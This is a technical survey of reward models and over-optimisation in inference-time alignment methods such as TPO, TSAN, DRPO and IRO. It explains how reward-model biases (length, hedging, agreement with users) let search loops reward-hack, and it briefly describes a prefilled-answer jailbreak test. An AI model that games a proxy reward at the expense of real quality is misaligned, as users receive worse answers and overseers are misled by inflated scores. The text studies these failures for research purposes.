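# Gradient-free inference-time alignment and over-optimisation against an imperfect reward model

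## Reward models, their errors and over-optimisation

A language model continues a piece of text called the prompt. It is first trained to predict text, but likely text is not always text that people find helpful, true or safe. Developers partly correct this with a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a score meant to predict how good people would judge the output to be. A computer can produce these scores far faster than human raters can read, so developers can use them to search for outputs, or for a version of the language model, that score well. Over-optimisation happens when this search goes so far that the score keeps rising while the actual quality falls.

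### Learning a score from comparisons

Developers usually build a reward model from comparisons, not from grades. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the steps. A language model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and an annotator marks the better one. The developers then train a scoring model on these pairs. It is typically a language model with an extra output layer, which Wu (2025), in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, calls a value head and which returns a single number where the original model would return the next word. Training adjusts the scores R until they predict the annotators' choices as well as possible under a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

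P(y₀ preferred to y₁, given prompt x) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting language model's average score was 0.

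Some developers replace human annotators with a judge, a language model prompted to score or criticise outputs. This costs less, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scores inherit the judge's blind spots and habits of language.

### Where the errors come from

A comparison records which response won but not why, so any feature that winning responses tend to share can raise the score, whether or not it made them better. The best-known example is length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that annotators' chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones often enough for reward models to learn length as a stand-in for quality. Tone can also raise the score. The benchmark that *BiasReducer* (2026) uses to test for superficial preferences covers length, assertiveness, sentiment, appeals to authority and agreement with the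 user.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured these errors in five reward models, four at or near the state of the art and one older. To test for length bias, they had each model compare a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem, about 180 words long, with a correct answer that was either about 170 words long or padded to nearly 480. Padding should not change which answer scores higher. The older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was unpadded, but usually preferred the correct answer when it was padded. Several of the newer models instead penalised padding, so a concise wrong answer could beat a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards length, and had overcorrected.

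Hedging had a larger effect. When Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right, the wrong answer scored higher in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the reward model. Familiar phrasing had a weaker effect. The correlation between the score and how closely a text resembled the style of a particular language model averaged about 0.1, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. Most of these tests used questions with checkable answers, and much less is known about the size of the same errors in open-ended writing.

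Unfamiliar inputs cause a different kind of error. The reward model was trained on the outputs of one language model at one time. Steering changes the outputs, and the more it changes them, the more often the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. Wang and colleagues argue that superficial signs of quality dominate the score where training data is sparse. Optimisation therefore tends to move outputs towards text that the reward model scores least reliably.

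Training a reward model on more comparisons improves the outputs it selects, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best quality each could deliver when used to select outputs. This peak quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. On either curve, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of comparisons.

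### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score that a method optimises, whether it comes from a reward model or a judge. The true reward is the quality that the proxy is meant to stand for. Nobody can observe the true reward directly, so researchers approximate it with human ratings, held-out tests or a stronger scorer. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained smaller proxies on its labels; Aouad and colleagues did the same with a 70-billion-parameter model. This makes large experiments affordable, but it also means that much of the evidence on over-optimisation concerns disagreement between two models and reflects human judgement only indirectly.

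Some reward model errors do no harm because they leave the ranking of answers unchanged. Suppose answer A deserves a 6 and answer B a 4. A reward model that adds 3 points to every answer scores them 9 and 7, so A still ranks first. A second reward model scores A correctly but adds 3 points to B, giving 6 and 7. B now ranks first, and the user receives an answer worth 4 when one worth 6 was available. The first model has the larger average error, 3 points compared with 1.5, but only the second does harm. Wang and colleagues therefore call a proxy reward misspecified when it ranks outputs differently from the true reward.

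When a method returns only the top-scoring answer, some ranking errors don't affect the output, such as swapping the third and fourth answers. Methods that make outputs more probable according to their scores are more sensitive, because they depend on the gaps between scores as well as the order, although a constant added to every score still cancels out.

Over-optimisation means pushing the proxy reward up past the point where the true reward starts to fall. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors, whether or not the true reward falls. An exploit is a kind of output that the proxy scores well above its true worth. Much of the literature uses over-optimisation and reward hacking interchangeably, but reward hacking can occur without over-optimisation. If a model pads its answers and the padding happens to include one useful example, the proxy reward might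 rise from 5 to 9 while the true reward rises from 5 to 6. Most of that proxy gain is reward hacking, but there is no over-optimisation yet. A developer who watches only for falling quality will miss reward hacking that occurs before the true reward falls.

### Changing the weights, or steering a frozen model

Wu's survey divides the uses of a reward model into those that update the language model's weights (the numbers set by training) and those that do not. The main method of the first kind is reinforcement learning. The language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. This repeats thousands of times. The result is a different model, and anything it learned from the reward model's errors carries over to every later prompt.

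The second kind, inference-time alignment, steers a model's outputs while it is in use and keeps its weights frozen. The reward model can guide the choice of words during generation, select among finished outputs, or supply feedback for a revision. Such a method is gradient-free if it uses only scores or text feedback and no derivative of the reward. Gradient-free methods suit people who can prompt a model but have no access to its weights.

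### Best-of-n and the winner's curse

The simplest gradient-free method, best-of-n, draws n outputs for the same prompt, scores each one, and returns the output with the highest proxy reward. For example, a model might write four answers to the question of why bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator. The correct explanation is that starch recrystallises faster in the cold. The scores below are invented, with errors of the kinds that Fein and colleagues measured.

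| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one line, denies that it happens | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B: mentions starch, explains little | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| C: correct and clear, but opens with a hedge | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| D: long and assured, wrongly blames drying | 4 | 8 | +4 |

Best-of-4 returns D, which has a proxy reward of 8 but a true reward of 4. Picking an answer at random would have done better, with an average true reward of 5. D won because the reward model overestimates its reward, even though the model's errors in the table average to zero.

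Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain: if every bidder estimates an item's value with some error, the highest bid tends to come from someone who estimated too high. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the size of the effect for a simple case. Let true quality vary among candidates with standard deviation s, and let the scores carry independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation e. The score of the best of n candidates then overstates its true quality by, on average,

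κₙ · e² / √(s² + e²)

where κₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. With s and e both equal to 1, the overstatement is 0.73 for four candidates and 1.25 for sixteen. Drawing more candidates makes the winning score less trustworthy.

In the same model, the winner's true quality also rises with n, but more slowly than its score. Gao and colleagues show that simple independent noise of this sort can never by itself make the true reward fall. For the true reward to fall, the errors have to be concentrated among the highest scores. Khalaf and colleagues built such a case by making the proxy identical to the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true one. Under best-of-n, the true reward rose and later fell.

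The source of the error also matters. Hu and Tang studied loops that rewrite a prompt and keep the version that does best on a small test, so the errors in these loops came from having few test items. In greedy loops, the final test score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. A reward model's bias towards confident-sounding answers will not average away like this, because scoring the same answer again gives the same mistake. The winner's curse can also occur without noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a noiseless example in which a slightly wrong model predicts a nearly optimal outcome for the option it recommends, but that option delivers nothing, because choosing the best prediction moves the decision to where the model is worst.

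### Distance from the base model, and the usual curve

To compare amounts of steering, researchers need a measure of how far the outputs have moved. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write π₀(y | x) for the probability that the base model gives output y to prompt x, and π(y | x) for the probability after steering. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

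with the sum running over all possible outputs. In words, it is the average, over the outputs that the steered system produces, of the logarithm of how much more probable steering has made them. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If nothing has changed, the divergence is 0. If the base model gives either of two answers with probability one half, and steering shifts this to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37 nats. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward to hold the model near its starting point.

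Plotted against such a measure, the proxy reward keeps climbing, while the true reward typically climbs at first and then turns down, as Gao and colleagues found for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The four answers about bread are enough to reproduce the shape. Taking every possible group of n answers from the table and averaging the results of best-of-n gives:

| n | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
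|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

A little selection removes the very poor answers, which the reward model identifies well enough. Further selection mostly finds answer D. The turning point, here n = 2, is the hacking threshold. Optimisation beyond this point lowers the true reward while the proxy reward still rises, so the proxy column alone is not enough to locate the threshold.

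This shape is typical but not universal. Khalaf and colleagues list three others for best-of-n and similar methods, in which the true reward improves throughout, falls from the first step, or falls and then recovers. Aouad and colleagues allow for a plateau instead of a decline. The shape depends on where the reward model's errors occur.

A prompt-construction loop steers a frozen model further than best-of-n does. In each round, it samples outputs, scores them and rebuilds the prompt from the results. Two features of the loop might protect against over-optimisation by limiting the effect of wrong scores, though neither corrects them. The loop never updates the model's weights, so the model itself cannot absorb the reward model's errors. A cap on the number of rounds, fixed in advance, can also stop the search before the proxy reward has climbed very far.

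## How a prompt-construction loop works

A prompt-construction loop rebuilds its prompt from scored outputs, so the reward model affects both the language model's prompt and which output the user receives.

### The general algorithm

Loops differ in detail, but the basic procedure is:

1. Sample N outputs from the frozen language model for the user's prompt.
2. Score each output with the reward model or judge, and store it with its score in a cache.
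3. Choose what goes into the next prompt. This can be outputs from the cache, their scores, a written critique of them, or a mixture.
4. Build the new prompt and sample N new outputs from it.
5. Score the new outputs and add them to the cache.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until T rounds are complete.
7. Return the best-scored output in the cache, or an output from the last round.

The scorer runs N times before the first round and N times in each of the T rounds, for a total of N × (T + 1) calls. That is 15 calls with N = 5 and T = 2, and 120 with N = 20 and T = 5. With T = 0, the loop is ordinary best-of-n.

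In round t, the model samples each output y from the distribution π(y | x, φₜ; θ), where x is the user's prompt, φₜ is the text the loop has added and θ denotes the model's weights. The loop searches for a better φ while keeping θ fixed, whereas reinforcement learning searches for a better θ.

Step 3 determines how much information about the reward reaches the language model. Some loops print the numerical score beside each earlier output, a method known as score-conditioned in-context learning. Others omit the scores and include only selected outputs or a critique.

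In step 7, the loop can return either the best output of the last round or the best output in the cache. Suppose the best score is 3 in the first batch, 6 after one round and 5 after two. The first option returns the output that scored 5, and the second returns the one that scored 6. If the loop returns the best cached output, extra rounds cannot lower the proxy reward of the final answer, although they can lower its true reward. The winner's curse can also do harm at two points, when an overrated output enters the next prompt and when one wins the final selection.

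### Test-time Preference Optimization

*Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents TPO, a loop that improves one answer at a time. A reward model scores the answers, and the language model itself does everything else.

In each round, TPO takes the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring answer from the whole cache. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the best universities for studying robotics, and four of the answers score −6.5, −5.2, −0.3 and −3.5. The answers that scored −0.3 and −6.5 go forward, labelled "chosen" and "rejected". The language model then does three things:

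- It compares the two answers and explains why one was chosen and the other rejected. Li and colleagues call this critique the textual loss.
- It turns the critique into suggestions for improvement, which they call the textual gradient.
- It applies the suggestions to write N new answers.

The names come from an analogy with training neural networks. TPO calculates no derivatives, and its "gradient" is a few paragraphs of advice.

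Another example uses the question "How do you get water in the desert?" The rejected answer suggested, in one sentence, digging a hole or collecting dew. The chosen answer listed five methods, from wells to fog harvesting, and briefly explained each. In its critique, the model described the chosen answer as comprehensive and detailed and the rejected one as oversimplified. It then suggested adding real cases, the limitations of each method, further tips and references. The new answer kept the five methods and added a place or people to each, such as the Bedouin for wells and the Atacama Desert for fog harvesting. It also ended with a passage on saving water, which included advice to use water-efficient appliances. It contained no references and little more about limitations than before. The round included no step to look up whether the new claims were true, such as the claim that Petra was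 built around a natural oasis.

The reward model's scores affect the rewriting only through the choice of these two answers. The scores come without explanations, so the language model's account of why one answer scored higher is a guess. In the robotics, desert and animation software examples, the language model's critique listed comprehensiveness as a reason. That may have been correct, but a reward model that simply favoured length would have scored the same kind of answer higher, and the language model could have written the same critique. The loop would then have turned a bias towards length into an instruction to add material.

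### What the TPO experiments measured

Li and colleagues ran TPO mainly on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that had learned to follow instructions from examples but had not been trained on preferences, which they call the SFT (supervised fine-tuning) model. They used two reward models, FsfairX and Tulu, in separate runs. By default, they used five answers per batch, with two rounds for the benchmarks and up to five rounds for tracking the reward.

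With both reward models, the average score of the sampled answers rose over the five rounds, with the largest gain in the first. After two rounds, the SFT model scored about as high as, or higher than, two models of the same size whose weights had been trained on preferences. One was Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Li and colleagues trained the other from the SFT model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which updates the weights to make the better answer in a pair more probable and the worse one less probable. FsfairX had picked the training pairs, so DPO and TPO could use the same reward model's preferences, DPO to change the weights and TPO to change the prompt.

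To test whether the contrast between good and bad answers mattered, Li and colleagues also ran a revision baseline, which repeatedly improves the best answer in the cache without showing the model a rejected one. Revision raised the SFT model's scores too, but TPO gained more from the second round onwards. On models that already had preference training, revision added little, while TPO still improved the scores. The revision baseline still depends on the reward model because it starts from the highest-scoring answer, so the comparison isolates only the effect of the rejected answer.

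TPO failed on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose average score fell over successive rounds. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker ability to follow written feedback. This kind of loop can optimise the reward only as well as its language model can interpret and apply a critique.

All these curves record the proxy reward, so they cannot show that the answers improved. For that, the benchmarks are more informative:

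| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | HH-RLHF (score) | XSTest (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 27.8 | 16.8 | 44.1 | −4.1 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| + TPO with FsfairX, N = 5, T = 2 | 33.0 | 40.5 | 69.7 | −0.6 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| + TPO with Tulu, N = 5, T = 2 | 33.2 | 39.5 | 70.5 | 0.1 | 89.8 | 70.0 |
| + TPO with FsfairX, N = 20, T = 5 | 37.8 | 55.7 | 77.5 | 0.4 | 89.6 | 71.8 |
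| DPO model | 32.3 | 23.1 | 50.4 | −2.8 | 89.8 | 63.4 |
| Instruct model | 36.9 | 34.9 | 59.0 | −0.5 | 88.7 | 66.4 |

The HH-RLHF column is the average FsfairX score on 500 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, so it is not an independent measure when TPO optimises FsfairX. The same applies to BeaverTails, a safety benchmark that Li and colleagues also scored with FsfairX. When TPO optimises Tulu, FsfairX is a separate check, and the HH-RLHF score still rises from −4.1 to 0.1. The gain is therefore not specific to one reward model, although both reward models are built on Llama models and may share errors.

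In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. This judge is separate from the reward model but can have similar biases. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. With FsfairX and two rounds, the raw win rate rose by 23.7 points and the length-controlled one by only 5.2, so a large part of the raw gain probably came from longer answers.

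The remaining two benchmarks do not depend on anyone's preferences between answers. XSTest checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones that sound similar, and a separate classifier labels which responses are refusals. MATH-500 checks answers to mathematics problems against known solutions, which makes it the most independent measure in the table. After two rounds of TPO, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 9.4 points with FsfairX and 8.2 with Tulu, so the gains were not limited to the proxy reward.

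The results are less encouraging in the heavier setting, which uses 120 scored answers instead of 15. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by a further 15.2 points, but accuracy on MATH-500 rose by only 0.6 points, or three problems out of 500, and XSTest fell by 0.8. These small changes are not evidence of over-optimisation, but most of the additional gain appeared on measures where the preferences of a judge or reward model could account for it.

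### Rounds, width and cost

Li and colleagues also compared TPO with best-of-n on 100 prompts drawn from AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and HH-RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. TPO with 15 scored answers won 65.2% of comparisons against best-of-30 and 57.5% against best-of-60. Rewriting the prompt therefore used scorer calls more effectively than drawing more answers from the original prompt. The comparison leaves out the extra work of writing critiques and reading longer prompts.

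Increasing the width, N, which is the number of answers per batch, can partly replace running more rounds. On HH-RLHF, TPO reached about the same reward with 15 answers per batch after two rounds, 10 after three, or 5 after four. By the formula above, these settings use 45, 40 and 25 scorer calls. A developer capped at two rounds can therefore still gain more proxy reward by raising N, although the benefit levelled off by about N = 20.

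TPO uses about 9.3 petaFLOPs (one petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations) for each question, compared with 72,840 for training the DPO model. That is about 0.013% of the training computation, but it recurs with every question. After roughly 7,800 questions, TPO would have used more computation than the training did.

### Showing the model several good answers

TPO shows its critic one good and one bad answer. Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Textual Self-Attention Network* that this wastes information, since one answer may be the clearest and another the most accurate. Their method, TSAN, puts the k highest-scoring answers into the prompt. The language model first analyses each answer's strengths and weaknesses, then uses the analysis to merge the answers into a new one. After a further critique, it writes M revised versions. The reward model scores the new answers, and the best k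 in the cache go into the next round. TSAN returns the highest-scoring answer from the whole run.

With k = 4 and M = 4, the scorer runs four times at the start and five times per round, once for the merged answer and four times for the revisions. Three rounds take 19 scorer calls and five take 29. TSAN imitates attention in text and does not alter the attention mechanism inside the language model, so it can run on a model available only through an API.

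Mo and colleagues describe single-number rewards as an information bottleneck that is highly susceptible to reward hacking. TSAN adds written analysis, but it still uses a single-number reward to choose which answers the model analyses and which one the user receives. As with TPO, the reward model is FsfairX, and the HH-RLHF and BeaverTails results are average FsfairX scores.

With five rounds each on a compressed version of the SFT model, TSAN scored higher than TPO on a newer version of Arena-Hard (8.5 to 6.0) and on XSTest (78.8% to 76.6%), but solved fewer of the mathematics problems (28.2% to 32.0%). On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small model whose scores fell under TPO, TSAN raised the reward over the first rounds. Mo and colleagues suggest that comparing concrete answers is easier for a weak model than following abstract criticism.

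On Qwen-3-Plus, a stronger commercial model, whether TSAN appeared to help depended on the measure. After five rounds, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 68.4% to 71.7%, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 65.1% to 57.6%. XSTest improved from 75.1% to 81.9%, and mathematics from 90.0% to 90.8%. The average FsfairX score on HH-RLHF fell from 2.47 to 1.96, which is odd because the loop returns the answer FsfairX scores highest from a pool that includes the model's first attempts. However, TSAN raised both win rates on two Llama models, Mistral-Small, and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss.

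### Prompts built for reuse

TPO and TSAN build a prompt for one answer and then discard it. Other loops search for a persistent prompt, an instruction or set of examples that developers save and reuse for later inputs. *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (Singla, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method of this kind, DRPO. A later method, GEPA, also produces a reusable prompt, rewriting prompts after a language model reflects on their failures.

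DRPO starts with 16 example questions, each with a model answer, and improves the answers one at a time. GPT-4 Turbo acts as the judge, scoring each answer and writing feedback, and also rewrites the answer using that feedback. The search keeps several promising versions at each step, a technique called beam search. DRPO then improves the system prompt, the general instruction that precedes every conversation. It tests each version on a question sampled from a set of 180, has the judge score the response, and rewrites the instruction.

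For each question, the judge selects the criteria that seem relevant from a prepared list and can propose new ones. The reward is the answer's average score across these criteria. For a question about the latest news, the judge might check whether the answer mentions the limits of the model's knowledge. This lets one method cover many kinds of question, but the judge can make errors in choosing the criteria as well as in scoring the answer.

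To answer each new question after the search ends, the language model uses the saved system prompt and the two saved examples most similar to the question. No scorer runs at this stage. With DRPO, the average rating of Mistral 7B without instruction training rose from 2.10 to 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 5. The instruction-trained version scored 3.66 with a basic prompt. These ratings came from another version of GPT-4 Turbo, closely related to the judge that DRPO had optimised against, so they are weak evidence about the true reward.

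Most of the benefit came from the examples. With the optimised examples and only a basic system prompt, Mistral 7B still scored 4.04. Singla and colleagues designed the examples to work across models and planned to release them publicly. If an example contained an exploit, such as a style that the judge overrates, it could affect the answers of any model that used it.

In a per-answer loop, a misleading critique affects only the answer it helped produce, but the reward model's bias remains, so the loop may find the same exploit on the next question. A persistent loop produces a prompt that is reused, so one error can affect thousands of answers without the loop running again. A cap on the number of rounds limits the search for that prompt, but not how long the prompt stays in use.

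However, a person can read a persistent prompt before anyone uses it. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that imprecise rewards could cause undesirable behaviour, and report that they reviewed the optimised prompts by hand and found no severe problems. Such a review is impractical for a loop that writes new critiques for every question. A manual review can also miss a fault that looks harmless, such as an instruction to be engaging that makes answers less accurate.

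### Two hard cases for "gradient-free"

TPO, TSAN and DRPO are clearly gradient-free because they use no derivative of the reward and update no weights. Two other methods for steering a frozen model each meet only one of these conditions.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses derivatives of the reward without updating any weights. Its method, GGRO, measures how uncertain the language model is about the next token (a word or piece of a word). Where the uncertainty passes a threshold, GGRO calculates how changing the token would affect the reward, inserts a token chosen by that calculation, and lets the model continue. It tries fewer than ten versions of each segment and keeps the one with the highest reward.

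Using the derivative reduced harmful answers in Lin and Zhang's test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model harmful requests and wrote the opening of a compliant answer to draw it into continuing. The model gave a harmful answer in 26% of cases with GGRO, and in 38% when they replaced the derivative with ordinary sampling and kept everything else the same. GGRO needs access to the reward model's internals, so unlike TSAN it cannot work from scores alone.

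Lin and Zhang found no sign, in the range they tested, that following a derivative directly towards a higher score makes over-optimisation worse. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult examination questions, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew to 48, while the reward kept climbing. GGRO's accuracy rose steadily as the number of versions per segment grew from one to eight, and its reward levelled off. They argue that this is because choosing among a few versions of a short segment rarely reaches the extreme scores where the reward model is least reliable. The comparison covers one reward model and one benchmark, and it does not show what would happen with many more versions per segment.

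Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Frozen LLMs by Reinforcement Learning*, present the opposite case. Their method, IRO, uses no derivative of the reward and leaves the language model frozen, but it trains a second, often much smaller, model called a value function. The value function reads an unfinished answer and predicts the score that the finished answer will receive. In each iteration, IRO does the following:

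1. It samples answers from the frozen model, guided by any value functions it has already trained.
2. It scores the finished answers with the reward model.
3. It trains a new value function to predict those scores from partial answers, by minimising the squared error of the prediction.

When the system answers a question, the value functions steer the frozen model as it writes. After t iterations, the probability of the next token a, given the text s so far, is ideally

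πₜ(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(V₀(s, a)/β₀ + … + Vₜ₋₁(s, a)/βₜ₋₁)

where π₀ is the frozen model, each V is a value function, and each β sets how cautiously to apply it. A token becomes more probable if the value functions predict that it leads to a high score. In practice, IRO samples several continuations at a time, keeps those with the highest predicted scores, and lets the reward model choose among the finished answers. Zhang and colleagues find that two or three iterations are often enough.

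They also prove that, under certain assumptions, this procedure approaches the policy with the highest possible expected reward as the numbers of iterations and samples grow. One assumption is that the frozen model already gives some probability to the text the best policy would write. The reward in this theorem comes from the reward model, so the theorem guarantees progress only on the proxy reward. The procedure can therefore, in principle, use trained value functions to steer a frozen language model all the way to the optimum of a flawed reward.

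The experiments used a more independent evaluation. Zhang and colleagues optimised summaries of online posts against a reward model with 1 billion parameters, then evaluated them with a separate 6.9-billion-parameter reward model and a judge that compared them with human-written summaries. Both measures improved over three iterations, so there was no over-optimisation that these evaluators could detect.

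Calling IRO gradient-free would be misleading, because training its value functions uses gradients of their prediction error, though not of the reward, and produces a new set of weights. If the reward model favours confident wrong answers, the value functions will learn to predict high scores for them and steer every later answer towards them. Freezing the language model does not prevent this, because the errors are in the value functions' weights.

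The DPO model that Li and colleagues trained completes the comparison:

| Method | Uses a derivative of the reward | Updates the language model's weights | Trains other weights | Where the result persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO, TSAN | No | No | No | Nowhere after the answer |
| DRPO | No | No | No | Saved prompt |
| GGRO | Yes | No | No | Nowhere after the answer |
| IRO | No | No | Yes | Value functions |
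| DPO | No | Yes | No | Language model |

"No gradients" and "no weight updates" are therefore separate properties. If a method doesn't need the reward's derivative, a developer can use any reward model or judge that returns a score. Leaving the weights unchanged keeps the reward model's errors out of them, but DRPO shows that those errors can still end up in a saved prompt.

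## Whether leaving the weights unchanged removes optimisation toward the reward

A stronger claim for leaving the weights unchanged is that it prevents over-optimisation altogether. The argument for that claim has three premises:

1. Over-optimisation happens when a method shifts a model's outputs towards the reward model's errors.
2. Only weight updates can build up such a shift.
3. A prompt-construction loop makes no weight updates.

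If all three are true, the loop is protected no matter how wrong the reward model is. The loop keeps the weights frozen by definition, so the argument depends mainly on whether a shift can build up without weight updates.

### Similar claims in recent papers

Some recent papers make claims similar to parts of this argument. *SwiftExplorer* (2026), a paper on image-generation models, says that training-free methods are "less prone to severe reward hacking" than methods that fine-tune the weights, which does not mean they are immune. The same passage warns that these methods can still narrow the range of images.

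*Experience as a Compass* (2026) comes closer to giving a reason. It describes a multi-agent system that improves by adding material from a library of past experience to its prompts. It calls the frozen base model an "implicit KL anchor" that prevents the system's behaviour from collapsing. The claim is about stability and not reward hacking, but if it were correct it would support the argument. The paper writes the new distribution over outputs as

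π_new(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(f(y, x))

where f is the bias that the added text introduces. The solution to an optimisation problem with a KL penalty has the same form, and such a penalty does hold a model near its starting point.

The formula alone does not limit how far the probabilities can shift from the base model's. Suppose the base model gives each of two answers a probability of one half. A shift to 90% and 10% fits the formula, with f equal to 0.59 and −1.61. A shift to 99.9% and 0.1% also fits, with f equal to 0.69 and −6.21. A KL penalty limits the shift because the developer sets the penalty's strength and the reward in advance, whereas here the added text determines how large f is.

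*Experience as a Compass* also argues that the outputs stay within the base model's support, the set of outputs to which it assigns nonzero probability. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a language model normally assigns nonzero probability to every sequence it is allowed to generate. Staying within the support therefore excludes almost no outputs.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that evolution strategies are less susceptible to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. Evolution strategies use no derivative of the reward, but they do change the model's weights, by trying random variations and moving towards those that score well. Frozen weights therefore cannot explain the result, so it does not support the argument that leaving the weights unchanged removes optimisation toward the reward.

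### Shifts without weight updates

The argument's account of over-optimisation is broadly right. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), over-optimisation depends on whether the reward model stays reliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation moves toward.

However, this account concerns the outputs, which can change without weight updates. A loop can change them by changing the text it adds to the prompt, and best-of-n changes the distribution of returned answers without altering the prompt or the weights θ.

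Best-of-n starts afresh on every call, so nothing builds up, but a loop's prompt carries information from one round to the next. Wahi concludes that a system can adapt even when its weights stay fixed, though the paper is a theoretical framework with no new language-model experiments. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also states that models with fixed parameters can adapt their outputs through context and feedback loops.

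The TPO experiments provide direct evidence of such a build-up. The average score of all newly sampled answers rose over the rounds. Picking the best answer from a larger cache could not raise this average, so the rewritten prompts must have changed what the model tended to write. Li and colleagues call the process "test-time training" and interpret the rise as convergence towards the reward model's preferences.

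Shifting a frozen model's outputs toward the reward does not always improve them. Faria and Smith report in *Sample, Don't Search* that search with a reward model often lowers quality as computation grows. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) documents reward hacking in a method that steers a frozen model.

### How attention can act like a training step

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, propose an explanation of how scores can shift a frozen model's outputs. They study score-conditioned in-context learning, where the prompt contains N earlier outputs and their scores. They list the outputs from lowest to highest score and end the prompt with an instruction to write one that scores higher.

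The explanation depends on attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its prompt. The position where the model is about to write has a query, and each earlier position has a key and a value. All three are lists of numbers. The more closely a key matches the query, the more the value at that position contributes to the result.

Kaneko and Baldwin represent each earlier output as an embedding yᵢ, a list of numbers that stands for its content, joined to its score rᵢ. They then choose the attention weights so that the key keeps only the score and the value keeps only the embedding. The match between query and key is now simply rᵢ, and the result is

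h_new = h + (η/N) · Σ rᵢ yᵢ

Here h is the hidden state, the internal representation from which the model predicts its output, and η is the step size. Outputs with higher scores pull the hidden state more strongly towards their embeddings. Kaneko and Baldwin assume that moving the hidden state towards an output's embedding makes that output more probable.

This resembles REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm of the policy gradient type. REINFORCE updates the weights as follows, where r̄ is the average score:

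θ ← θ + (η/N) · Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

The term after the bracket is a gradient, which gives the direction of weight change that most rapidly increases the probability of output yᵢ. The update therefore makes outputs that scored above average more probable and those that scored below average less probable.

To compare the two, Kaneko and Baldwin calculate the same gradient for the hidden state instead of the weights. In their simplified model it equals yᵢ − ȳ, where ȳ is the average embedding under the model's current predictions. The differences from the average score, rᵢ − r̄, add up to zero, so ȳ cancels out of the sum, which leaves (η/N) · Σ (rᵢ − r̄) yᵢ. This equals the attention update when the prompt contains scores with the average already subtracted.

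The four answers about bread show what this means under a flawed reward model. The average proxy reward and the average true reward are both 5, which gives these differences:

| Answer | Proxy reward minus average | True reward minus average |
|---|---|---|
| A: one line, denies that it happens | −3 | −3 |
| B: mentions starch, explains little | −1 | 0 |
| C: correct and clear, but opens with a hedge | +1 | +4 |
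| D: long and assured, wrongly blames drying | +3 | −1 |

REINFORCE and the attention update both pull hardest towards D, which is wrong, when they use the proxy scores. The true rewards would make both pull towards C and slightly away from D. Freezing the weights does not change this calculation.

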